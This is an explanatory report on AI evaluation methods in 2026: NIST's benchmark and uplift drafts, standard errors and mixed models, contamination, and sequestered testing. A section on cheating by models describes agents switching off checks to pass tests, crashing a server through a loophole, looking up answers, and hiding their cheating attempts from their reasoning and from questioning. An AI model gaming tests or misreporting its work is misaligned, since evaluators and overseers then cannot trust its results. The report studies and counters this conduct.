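- Safety: whether it keeps to set limits, and how much harm it does when it fails.

A single run cannot distinguish model A, which scored 81%, from another model that gets the same score by always solving the same 162 problems and always failing the same 38. With the other model, the charity could find out what those 38 have in common and send such cases to an accountant. Model A gets 44 problems right or wrong by chance, so the charity has a harder time knowing which answers to check.

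Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability barely improved. As agents, the models often handled real technical faults well, but a harmless change of wording could make them fail.

The researchers also found that errors in a benchmark can distort measures of predictability more than they distort accuracy. They discovered this with τ-bench, which tests customer service agents and has some wrong answers in its key. Suppose an agent is 95% confident on each of 100 tasks and gets 95 right, but ten of those are marked wrong because of errors in the key. Its measured accuracy drops from 95% to 85%, which is still fairly high. But the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grows from zero to ten points, so a well-calibrated agent looks overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with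 verified answers, almost every agent's predictability score improved.

The researchers asked NIST to make reliability a fifth design principle and to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. The draft presents the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In their own tests, the researchers ran each task five times. They also wanted evaluators to vary the wording and conditions, prompt systems to state their confidence, and report the worst failures as well as the average. They supported releasing transcripts because their own safety checks depended on them. When they used a language model to check the τ-bench transcripts, the most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund.

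Adding five runs under each of three altered conditions to the five under normal conditions would raise the evaluator's bill for one model from $180 to $720. The extra runs are affordable for short tax problems, but much less so for agents that work on a single task for hours.

The argument for repeated runs is strong, since no one can measure consistency from one attempt. The finding that reliability has lagged behind accuracy is less certain. It depends on how the researchers combined their metrics, and they call their results preliminary because they used few benchmarks. They also note that 90% accuracy may be enough when a person checks the work but not when the system acts alone. As a reasonable compromise, NIST could therefore require repeated runs for systems that act alone and leave them optional for tools whose drafts a person checks.

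The researchers' work has already reached other governments. In July, the Network referred readers who test agents to the Princeton study. The Network's advice to run several trials agrees with the researchers' comment, but it lets the number depend on the evaluator's budget.

### The civil rights groups' letter

Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups were more concerned about the first stage of the draft. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance describes using the draft to test whether several language models showed racial bias when they recommended houses, for example by steering buyers towards particular areas. The alliance concluded that an evaluator's most important decisions are about what to measure, and that a well-run test can still miss the harms that matter most.

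Suppose two buyers each ask a chatbot for a three-bedroom house under $400,000, and their requests differ only in the race they mention. The chatbot gives them lists of houses in different neighbourhoods. A benchmark that checks the price and the number of bedrooms would give both lists full marks. To find the problem, an evaluator has to send many of these pairs and compare the neighbourhoods.

The letter asks NIST to include disparate treatment and disparate impact in the objectives (practice 1.1) for systems used in fields such as housing, lending and employment. Disparate treatment is a difference in outputs for otherwise identical requests. Disparate impact occurs when a system applies the same rule to everyone but still has worse results for one group. Under practice 1.2, evaluators would have to record whether their benchmark can detect either one. The groups also want stricter standards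 and new public benchmarks for these fields, as well as monitoring after a system goes into use.

According to the letter, NFHA's automatic scoring missed invented information and faults in the prompt template, which people found by checking the raw data. NFHA also risked a provider withdrawing the language model that did the scoring, which would stop the test from working. An evaluator can switch to another scoring model, but the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones.

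Several of the requests use the word "require", and NIST can't require anything in a voluntary guideline. Monitoring after deployment also seems to belong outside a document on benchmarks. But asking evaluators to record whether a benchmark can detect discrimination would fit the draft well and take almost no effort. The Network did not address the subject in July, and its guide excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, which probably rules out most tests for discrimination.

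### Comments that NIST did not plan to publish

NIST asked for comments by email until 31 March 2026 and said that it did not plan to publish them. The two comments above are available because their authors published them. The Box Commons also published its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), which asks NIST to consider people without technical training who use test results, and points out that results increasingly inform certification and insurance.

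Developers had the same choice. Suppose one told NIST that running every task five times would delay its releases, and the final text left the number of runs optional. A reader could compare the two versions and see that the Princeton researchers had not got what they wanted, but could not tell whether NIST had rejected their argument on its merits or accepted the developer's. NIST warned commenters that their emails may be subject to public disclosure, so someone could request them under the US Freedom of Information Act. But that law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and a firm's comment about costs may contain such information.

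Firms also had chances to influence the text before the public could comment on it, and may already have raised their main concerns in person by then. NIST says the draft reflects its centre's experience testing advanced models with leading American AI organisations. In December 2025, before the draft came out, the centre hosted the Network's members and industry representatives in San Diego to discuss good practice in automated tests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) adds that the preliminary consensus from these discussions reflects much of the centre's work, including the draft.

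Privacy may have made some firms more candid about what tests cost them. NIST could keep most of that candor and be more open by publishing the requested changes, without names, and its reasons for accepting or rejecting each.

### Why a benchmark cannot measure uplift

When NIST announced the benchmark draft, it said it expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. In November 2026 it released its draft on uplift, SP 2400-801. Uplift is a property of people using a model, whereas a benchmark tests the model alone.

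Suppose the charity's volunteers, working from reference books, get 70% of the tax problems right, and Model A gets 81%. With the model's help, the volunteers might reach 90% if they and the model catch most of each other's mistakes. They might also drop to 65% if they leave out facts when they describe a case and then trust the model's answer. The benchmark score is compatible with either result, because the benchmark supplied all the facts and nobody had to decide whether to believe the answer.

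The gap can be wider in manual work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes uplift in knowledge from what it calls real uplift, an improvement in what an unskilled person can do in a laboratory. Much of that ability is tacit knowledge, which people normally acquire through years of practice. A beginner might contaminate a cell culture even when following advice from a model that could answer every written question about growing cells.

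A high score can also exaggerate the danger if the answers are in any textbook, because someone with an internet connection may do just as well without the model. An uplift study therefore needs a comparison with what people can already achieve.

### How an uplift study works

The usual design is a randomised trial. The researchers recruit people like those whose performance they care about and assign them at random to two groups, which makes it unlikely that the more talented people all end up in the same one. In the laboratory pilot, the participants had no experience of biology laboratories. One group had an AI system and the internet, and the other had the internet alone. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time, and ideally the markers do not know which group the work came from. The researchers should also write down in advance what will count as success.

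The basic result is

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI.

Suppose the charity runs such a trial with a difficult tax return. If 50% of the volunteers with the model get it right, and 30% of those without it do, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

The charity has to recruit enough people to distinguish a real effect from luck. For a conventional test that would detect a real difference 80% of the time, the number needed in each group is roughly

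n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates without and with AI. For 30% and 50%, that gives about 90 people in each group, or 180 in all. To detect a rise from 30% to 40%, the charity would need about 350 in each group.

Even a study of 180 people would not measure uplift precisely. If 45 of 90 succeed with the model and 27 of 90 without it, the 95% range for the uplift is about 6 to 34 points. With ten people in each group and the same success rates, the range would be about −22 to 62 points. A small study is useful for trying out a method, but finding no clear uplift in one is only weak evidence that there is none.

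The study would need fewer people if each person worked on one return with the model and a different one without it, because the researchers could compare each person's two results. The order has to vary, since volunteers may do better on their second return just from practice. This design doesn't suit a skill that people learn during the study, because someone who has learnt a technique from the model cannot unlearn it before working without the model.

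### The cost in people and time

If each volunteer needs three hours, including training, the tax trial takes 540 volunteer hours. At $30 an hour, that comes to $16,200, not including the cost of running the trial or marking the returns. The most expensive benchmark test of model A in the table cost $180.

A laboratory study would cost far more. If each of 180 beginners spent two 40-hour weeks on the task, their 14,400 hours would cost $432,000 at the same rate, excluding instructors, equipment and materials. If the laboratory had room for ten people at once, the study would last 36 weeks. It would also need a safe task that resembles the dangerous one, which raises the same doubts about validity as the stand-ins in the ARIA pilot.

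The time may be a bigger problem for a developer than the money, because after 36 weeks the study would describe a model that few customers still use. The researchers also need the developer to keep that model available and unchanged throughout, perhaps with its safeguards off.

Testers could save money by running full uplift studies only occasionally and using benchmarks in between. If a new model scores about the same as one whose uplift they have measured, they have some reason to expect similar uplift, though a model that gives clearer explanations could help people more without scoring higher. Testers could also save money by comparing people who use a new model with the internet-only group from an earlier study. But search engines now show AI-written answers, so people with only the internet may do better in 2027 than in 2025. Using the 2025 group for comparison would then overstate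 the new model's uplift.

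## Statistical models for benchmark scores, 2026

The charity's evaluator could use 1,000 attempts on 200 tax problems or on 1,000 different ones, and the better choice depends on what she wants to know. In February 2026, NIST published a report on this choice, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3). It distinguishes two properties that evaluators often conflate in a single score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular items in a benchmark, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all possible items like them.

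The average score is a reasonable estimate of both. But generalised accuracy is more uncertain, because the benchmark could have contained different items.

Benchmark accuracy is the right target when the items themselves matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives as examples a driving theory test with published questions and important unsolved problems. A developer also needs it when checking whether an update has broken anything in its own test suite. The tax charity needs generalised accuracy, because its clients' problems will differ from the 200 in the test.

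### Deriving the two standard errors

Suppose the charity's evaluator tests another model, C, on her 200 final problems. C always solves 100 of them and solves each of the other 100 on 40% of attempts, so its accuracy is 70%. She gives the model K attempts at each of n problems.

If the model has a chance p of solving a problem, the result of one attempt (1 or 0) has variance p(1 − p). That is zero for the problems C always solves and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the others. The average, W, is 0.12. The score is the mean of n × K independent attempts, so the standard error for benchmark accuracy is

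√(W / (n × K)).

With five attempts per problem, this is √(0.12/1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points.

For generalised accuracy, the evaluator must also allow for the draw of problems. Let B be the variance of p from one problem to the next. Every problem here is 30 points above or below the average, so B = 0.3² = 0.09. C's average on a single problem varies because problems differ in difficulty (B) and because of luck in the K attempts (W/K). Averaging over n independently drawn problems divides the sum by n, which gives a standard error of

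√((B + W/K) / n).

With five attempts per problem, the standard error is √((0.09 + 0.12/5)/200), or about 2.4 points. The evaluator can therefore estimate C's accuracy at about 68% to 72% on these 200 problems, and about 65% to 75% on problems of this kind in general.

| Problems | Attempts at each | Total attempts | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
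| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

More attempts per problem shrink only W/K. Even with unlimited attempts at the 200 problems, the standard error for generalised accuracy would be √(0.09/200), or 2.1 points. One attempt at each of 1,000 different problems gives a much better estimate and takes a quarter of the computing needed for 20 attempts at each of the 200.

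With one attempt per problem, B + W/K equals 0.21, or 0.7 × 0.3, so the formula matches the rough one for the law exam. The rough formula is therefore valid for generalised accuracy but too cautious for benchmark accuracy, as NIST's *New Report* also notes. Treating five attempts at 200 problems as 1,000 separate problems errs in the opposite direction, giving a standard error of 1.4 points for generalised accuracy instead of the correct 2.4.

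The choice between benchmark and generalised accuracy can affect whether one model looks significantly better than another. Suppose model D scores 74% on the same problems, with five attempts at each, and varies about as much as C. The standard error of the difference in benchmark accuracy is √(1.1² + 1.1²), or about 1.5 points, so D is almost certainly better on these 200 problems. For generalised accuracy, some of the variation due to the choice of problems cancels because both models tend to find the same problems hard. If the models' per-problem averages have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 2.4 points, and the 95% range for D's lead runs from about −1 to 9 points. NIST warns that pairs like this may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

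### How the mixed model works

Keller and colleagues also recommend a method that estimates the difficulty of each item, the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM). NIST notes that researchers in other fields use it routinely but few AI evaluators do. A simple version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d,

where p is the chance that a certain AI model solves a certain item, a is the AI model's ability and d is the item's difficulty. The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. The model is "mixed" because it gives each AI model its own fixed ability but treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation σ.

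An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of solving an item of average difficulty (d = 0) and a 27% chance of solving a hard one (d = 2). If its ability rises to 2, the chances become 88% and 50%. Software estimates the abilities, difficulties and σ that best fit the right and wrong answers. An item that even strong AI models usually get wrong receives a high difficulty.

The analyst calculates generalised accuracy by averaging p over the bell curve of difficulties. For an ability of 1 and a σ of 2, the result is about 65%. That is lower than the 73% for an average item, because the model's chance of a correct answer falls more on hard items than it rises on easy ones.

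The same σ shows how much of the variation comes from the items. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use a model of this family and explain that a single answer has a built-in variance of π²/3, or about 3.3, on the log-odds scale. With a σ of 2, the items contribute a variance of 4, so they account for 4/(4 + 3.3), or 55%, of the variation in one AI model's answers, and inconsistency on the same item accounts for the other 45%.

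This simple version assumes that the items have the same order of difficulty for every AI model. Hardy and colleagues add a term for each pair of AI model and item, which allows for an AI model that is unusually good at an item most others get wrong.

### The study of 22 models

Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 advanced language models' answers to three benchmarks. One benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite tests general knowledge in many languages.

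On GPQA-Diamond, the three ways of estimating generalised accuracy gave similar scores but different ranges. The simple average gave the widest ranges, averaging repeated trials gave narrower ones, and the GLMM gave the narrowest.

The difficulty estimates also showed that chemistry was harder for these models than physics or biology. The question writers' labels, such as "hard undergraduate" and "expert", had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. An extreme difficulty estimate can also help an evaluator find a faulty question, such as one with a wrong answer in the key.

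A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: solving word problems about small tables of data and judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. When two tasks have the same average score p, more variance between questions (B) means less variance within them (W), because B + W = p(1 − p). An evaluator with money for extra tests should write more table questions, but repeating questions would help more on the logic task than on the table task.

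### When the assumptions fail

The GLMM gets some of its precision from assumptions, and NIST says that its advantage depends on a well-specified model. It assumes that a model's log-odds of solving each problem follow a bell curve, but Model C's fall into two groups, and they are infinite for any problem it always solves. Software would still fit a bell curve to these results, so the analyst has to check the fit.

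The choice of method can make evidence look much stronger. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of scientific papers and found that the best human reviewers scored higher than GPT-5.2 on correctness. When the researchers compared scores paper by paper, the p-value was 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05. When they used a mixed model of the individual review comments, it was below 0.001, which they attribute to the model's greater statistical power. But *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had only 20 items, and its researchers attribute their mixed model's narrow range partly to its assumptions and partly to a numerical shortcut that understates extreme values.

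The standard error formula for generalised accuracy assumes that items are drawn independently, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions about it wrong. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. The same adjustment nearly doubled the standard error for a mathematics test with the same 250 questions in ten languages.

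The most serious problem is that generalised accuracy assumes a random sample of items, and most benchmarks are not random samples. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling. In 12.3%, the researchers used only data that were readily available, and in another 27.0% they partly did so. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 questions selected from a larger set of 448, whose designers wanted questions that are hard to answer with a web search. "All items like these" therefore means questions that would pass the same selection, and a narrow range around the score is weak evidence of how well a model answers science questions in general.

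In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) measured how much benchmarks leave out when their entries are selected. Of ten widely used benchmarks, mostly for search, recommendation and predicting links between facts, seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they were drawn from. Li could restore the missing entries for one of them, which was based on a dictionary database. Restoring them reversed the order of one of the 15 pairs formed by five trained programs and a simple baseline. The reversal did not appear on a different metric, and it disappeared when Li reweighted the restored entries to resemble the original ones. This is reassuring about most of the rankings on that benchmark, but the reversal could not have been predicted from a standard error calculated on the original entries.

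Li's arithmetic gives evaluators a simple check. If a benchmark leaves out a share w of the cases that matter, a lead disappears once it is smaller among the excluded cases by more than

lead on the benchmark / w.

Suppose model A beats model B by five points on the charity's problems, which cover people with one job, but 60% of the charity's clients have more complicated affairs. B would be the better choice overall only if it beat A by more than 3.3 points on the complicated returns, a swing of more than 8.3 points (5/0.6) from the benchmark result. The evaluator can't learn from the benchmark whether B does that well, but she can judge whether it is plausible, or test 50 such returns to get a rough idea.

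The test's set-up causes variation too. In a study of coding tests, Anthropic found that scores rose steadily as the computers running them had more memory, by about 1.5 points on one benchmark of 227 problems. Hardy and colleagues studied the larger effect of the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and turns its answers into actions. They define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models:

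V_model / (V_model + V_task/t + V_scaffold/s + V_rest/(t × s)).

Here t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. V_model is the variance in ability, V_task and V_scaffold are the variances that arise because models do better on some tasks or with some scaffolds than others, and V_rest is the remaining variance. Adding tasks cannot reduce V_scaffold/s, just as adding attempts cannot reduce B. Across 22 agent benchmarks, the reliability of rankings was at least 0.935 for model-scaffold combinations, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models themselves. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1.

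### Simpler methods from company researchers

Much of this arithmetic came from industry. In November 2024 Miller, who worked at Anthropic, published a formula for repeated trials equivalent to the one above for generalised accuracy. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) defines the target as the average over a "question universe", which it argues should matter more to researchers than the observed average. Keller and colleagues added a separate treatment of benchmark accuracy and an argument for mixed models. A firm that wants only an error range for one model's score can use Miller's method, which needs fewer assumptions and no special software.

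Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question. Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between advanced models' scores on individual questions, so this comparison usually narrows the range without further testing. Wang, a researcher at Meta, later measured the effect in more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, a comparison that ignores the pairing can reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers lowers that minimum to between two and four points. Wang found that most of the noise left after pairing usually comes from inconsistent answers to the same question. Repeated attempts are therefore more useful for comparing two similar models than the table for model C suggests.

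Evaluators may want to lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, so that they need fewer repeated attempts. Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model at that setting. If the charity's problems were true-or-false questions, C would always give its most likely answer at a temperature of zero, so it would always miss the questions it used to get right 40% of the time. Its score would drop from 70% to 50%. Its answers would be consistent, but the standard error for generalised accuracy would be 3.5 points, higher than with a single attempt at the normal temperature.

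*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that standard errors like Miller's suit benchmarks with thousands of items but are usually far too small on small, specialised ones. If a model gets all 30 questions in a test right, the rough formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/30), which is zero. Yet a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get a perfect score about 4% of the time. This matters for government testing, where one set of hacking tasks in the o1 test had only 13 items.

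### What developers report

Developers have had simple formulas since 2024 at the latest, but many still omit more basic information. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric came with the settings needed to repeat the test, which for most tests were only the temperature and maximum answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations.

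In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported the same model's result on the same benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none. Some developers may have published settings in documents that the survey did not collect, since it relies on a community database rather than a full census, but a reader comparing scores on a leaderboard would not have those settings either.

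Only 1.8% of the model-benchmark pairs in the survey had results from more than one party. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold about half the time. On one test, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and the evaluation group Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%, a difference too large to be due to chance.

Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because the threshold does not account for chance. If two organisations each tested model C once on the same 200 problems, their scores would differ by more than five points about one time in seven. Some of the survey's larger gaps may also come from errors in its name matching, which identified the right benchmark in only 77% of a test sample.

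The survey's main findings concern settings and don't show how many developers report error bars, though its records have an optional field for uncertainty. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo looked at charts from several laboratories. When the charts had error bars at all, the bars nearly always showed one standard error either way, often without a label. Such a bar is about half as wide as a 95% range and has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, though readers tend to treat it as almost certain to. Arawjo found only one organisation, METR, that used 95% ranges.

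In one label that Arawjo criticises, Anthropic says it computed its error bars by "bootstrap sampling within problems" but doesn't say whether they are standard errors or 95% ranges. "Within problems" suggests that they cover only the variation in a model's answers to the same problems, as the standard error for benchmark accuracy does. For model C, that bar would extend 1.1 points either way. A customer who mistook it for the 95% range on new problems would underestimate the uncertainty by a factor of more than four.

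### The cost of testing many versions

Calculating error ranges for benchmark scores costs little. *evalci* (2026) describes a free program that takes the table of right and wrong answers that testing software already produces and returns an error range or a comparison between models. Running the tests costs more, especially for a firm that checks dozens of versions before each release.

At the highest price in the tax example, one attempt at each of the 200 problems costs $36, and five attempts at each cost $180. Testing 50 versions would cost the firm $1,800 with single attempts or $9,000 with five. But it doesn't need the same precision for every version. When it compares two versions on the same problems, it can detect a drop of about seven points with single attempts and about three points with five. Testing 45 versions with single attempts and the five most promising with five attempts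 per problem would cost $2,520.

One attempt at each of 1,000 problems also costs $180 per version, but somebody has to write 800 more problems. At a hypothetical price of $50 each, these would cost $40,000, or $800 per version if the firm uses them for 50 versions. A firm has little reason to pay this if it only wants to catch faults in updates, but it has more reason if it advertises its model as good at tax, because that is a claim about generalised accuracy.

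Statistical models can make some of this testing cheaper. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), a model fitted to five attempts per task closely tracked results from 80. Hardy and colleagues calculate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking of AI models from 0.44 to 0.75, and that better allocation could cut costs by up to 83%. Both are projections, and the first assumes that setting up another benchmark costs nothing, so the saving would be smaller for an engineer who has to get an agent running in eight unfamiliar test environments.

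Testing many versions also creates an error that a single version's range does not cover. Suppose a firm tests 20 versions, each exactly as good as model C, with five attempts per problem, and reports the best result. On average that result will be about 72%, two points too high, because the firm has picked the version that scored highest by chance. Retesting that version and reporting only the new score removes this error and costs another $180.

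The greater drawback for developers may be commercial. In a public comparison that *evalci* reanalysed, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant once the program had corrected for the number of comparisons. A developer with a two-point lead gains nothing from a chart that shows the lead could be due to chance. The developer could still let others do the calculation by publishing which numbered items each model got right on each attempt, as NIST's benchmark draft suggests evaluators consider. These results would not have to include the questions, so the developer could publish them for a private benchmark too.

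## Held-out test data and cheating by models, 2026

An error range does not help if the test answers were in the model's training data or the model finds them during the test, and both can happen with public benchmarks.

Researchers can measure training contamination by writing new questions that closely resemble the public ones and comparing models' scores on the two sets. In 2024 a team at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and tests to AI developers, wrote about 1,200 school arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular public set. Some models' accuracy dropped by up to 8% on the new problems, while the most advanced models of the time lost little or nothing. Contamination can therefore change how models rank, because it raises some models' scores more than others.

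Scale also caught models looking up answers during a test. The models had found answers to some questions on Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. When Scale blocked access to the site, performance on those questions fell by about 15%, according to CAISI's *Background*, which the US centre published under its old name in late 2025. If such questions made up 3% of a benchmark, its overall score would drop by less than half a point. But a model can look up answers even to a benchmark that is newer than the model and so cannot have been in its training data.

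### How agents cheat, and how often

The centre searched its own old test records for cheating. Hamin and Edelman (2025), in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as solving a task through a gap between what the evaluator wants to measure and how the test works. The definition includes cases where the model didn't understand that it was cheating or the instructions didn't forbid it. Two forms are solution contamination, in which the model gets information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic marking program without doing the intended task.

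Language models searched the transcripts for suspicious behaviour, and staff checked each successful case. The shares below are lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases.

| Test | What models did | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
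| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacking servers) | Crashed the server without using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

These averages combine models that cheated at different rates. In the bug-fixing test, five models each tried 498 tasks once, and CAISI found that all five cases of grader gaming came from one model, OpenAI's o4-mini. In one case, o4-mini disabled a program's failing internal check without fixing the cause. Cheating raised its score by one percentage point, less than the standard error of about two points for a test of that size.

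The problem was bigger on CVE-Bench. A model has to attack a server through a specific known flaw, but the marking program checked only for the resulting damage, such as the server going offline. GPT-4o flooded the server with random data rather than using the flaw. The centre's version had only 15 tasks, so each was worth nearly seven points. More than one model found the loophole in some of them.

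That version was also partly private. Secrecy keeps questions out of training data and search results, but it doesn't stop a model from exploiting a weak grading program the first time it encounters one.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess the hidden string in a hacking challenge, and none succeeded. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and CyberScoop reported that all five tried to cheat. The models did not reliably disclose these attempts when asked, and their written reasoning often left them out.

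Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured cheating more directly by making versions of common benchmarks that nobody could solve honestly, so any success was proof of cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases. The centre's rates are probably much lower because ordinary tasks can also be solved honestly.

### What the centre changed

The centre now runs its coding tests offline. Doing the same for its hacking tests would have made them less realistic, because models had been using the internet as a human attacker would, to install software, read documentation and consult a database of factored numbers. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the hacking tests now allow software installation and access to a list of approved sites.

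The centre also rewrote its instructions. The old ones for CVE-Bench told models to use only what they had been given, although staff thought it reasonable to download the target's source code. The new ones allow this, forbid looking up ready-made attacks, and state that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure. When a rule is unwritten, a model that follows it can score lower than one that ignores it.

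For coding tasks, CAISI suggests checks that the model cannot see. Suppose a task asks for a program that doubles any number, and the visible checks use 2 and 5. A model could write code that returns 4 and 10 for those two inputs but fails for every other number. That code would fail a hidden check that uses 7.

Finding cheating still requires reading transcripts. At a cheating rate of 0.2%, a person who reads 100 of them at random has only an 18% chance of seeing a case, so the centre uses several language models as reviewers. It began with "overzealous" reviewers that flagged too much, then refined their instructions after staff had checked the flags. The reviewers became more reliable when staff gave them the intended solution to each task. Evaluators can discard the attempts that break the rules if there are only a few, or have an automatic reviewer mark them as failures if there are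 many.

### NIST's programme of sequestered tests

In July 2026 another part of NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which returns to the method of the face recognition tests by testing outside models on secret data. NIST's road map (NIST, 2026) describes two ways to take part. A data provider supplies a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and learns how leading models perform. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on data it cannot have trained on.

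To submit a model, a developer signs a participation agreement and makes the model work with NIST's software interface. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as its capacity allows. According to NIST's *FAQs*, it protects the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that is not secret. It then publishes the score and its uncertainty under the model's name and, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*, identifies the submitting organisation. A developer that expects a poor result therefore has a reason not to submit its model.

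The first three tasks all involve interpreting images:

- **Quantum science.** A quantum dot is a tiny semiconductor structure that traps single electrons. The model sees part of a measurement diagram and gives the probabilities that it shows no dot, one dot or two. There are 641 images, and four experts independently checked the labels.
- **Genomics.** The model sees an image of DNA sequencing data and a list of genetic variants, and decides whether the whole list is correct. The 10,000 images concentrate on difficult regions of the genome.
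- **Public safety.** The model sees three frames from a scripted video, mostly filmed from a distance, and says whether they show evidence of a public safety event. There are 3,000 sets of frames.

AITE's evaluation period was due to begin in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. At the July launch, AITE had results for only one model, an open one from autumn 2025 listed as "Example Model 1" in NIST's *AITE Test Results*. Lower scores are better on all three tasks. The last column gives the score, calculated from NIST's formulas, of a simple program that ignores the images.

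| Task | Example model (95% range) | Ignoring the images |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 or lower |
| Genomics | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) | 0.50 |
| Public safety | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) | 1.00 |

For the quantum task, NIST (2026) defines the error on each image as

Σ (model's probability − correct probability)² / 3,

where the sum covers the three possible states, and averages this over all the images. A program that always answers one third for each state has an error of (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9)/3, or 0.22, when the correct state is certain, and a smaller one when it is not. The example model did worse than this, but it may still have recognised many of the diagrams. If the correct states are certain, a model that always answers with complete confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0.27, because each wrong answer costs 0.67. Such a model would need to learn when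 to doubt itself.

The genomics score is the average of two error rates, the share of faulty lists the model accepts and the share of correct lists it rejects (NIST 2026). A program that accepts every list scores 0.50. The example model did worse, scoring 0.56, and with 10,000 images the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Reversing all its answers would have improved its score to 0.44, so it may have consistently misread something in the images.

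The public safety result looks much better, but its meaning depends on an odd choice of costs. NIST (2026) calculates the score as

P_miss + β × P_fa, with β = (C_fa / C_miss) × (1 − P_event) / P_event.

NIST assumes that 1% of cases are real events and weights a false alarm 20 times as heavily as a miss, so β = 20 × 99, or 1,980. A single false alarm in 3,000 sets would then add at least 0.66 to the score, so the example model's score of 0.07 would mean that it raised no false alarms and missed 7% of events.

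It seems strange to treat a false alarm as 20 times worse than a missed emergency. If NIST meant that a missed emergency is 20 times worse, β would be about 5, and a model could score 0.07 by missing 2% of events and raising false alarms on 1% of the other videos.

NIST tells readers not to expect similar results on new data or tasks. It hopes to have hundreds of tasks eventually, which may allow some generalisation. In the first phase, it will add very few tests and models.

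### DualChem

On 28 October 2026 Scale AI announced DualChem, the first benchmark from a CRADA it signed with the centre in February 2025. The benchmark covers dual-use chemistry, meaning knowledge that can serve both legitimate research and harmful purposes.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), the centre and other government specialists influenced the scope and question categories. Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave FedScoop the example of a question about synthesising a protein, where a similar process could make either a good material or a bad one.

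Scale tested more than 30 models. They averaged about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly four points, so the best models were clearly above average.

Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% alone and 48% with a language model's help. Sehwag's announcement does not say how many people took part or whether the unaided group could use a search engine.

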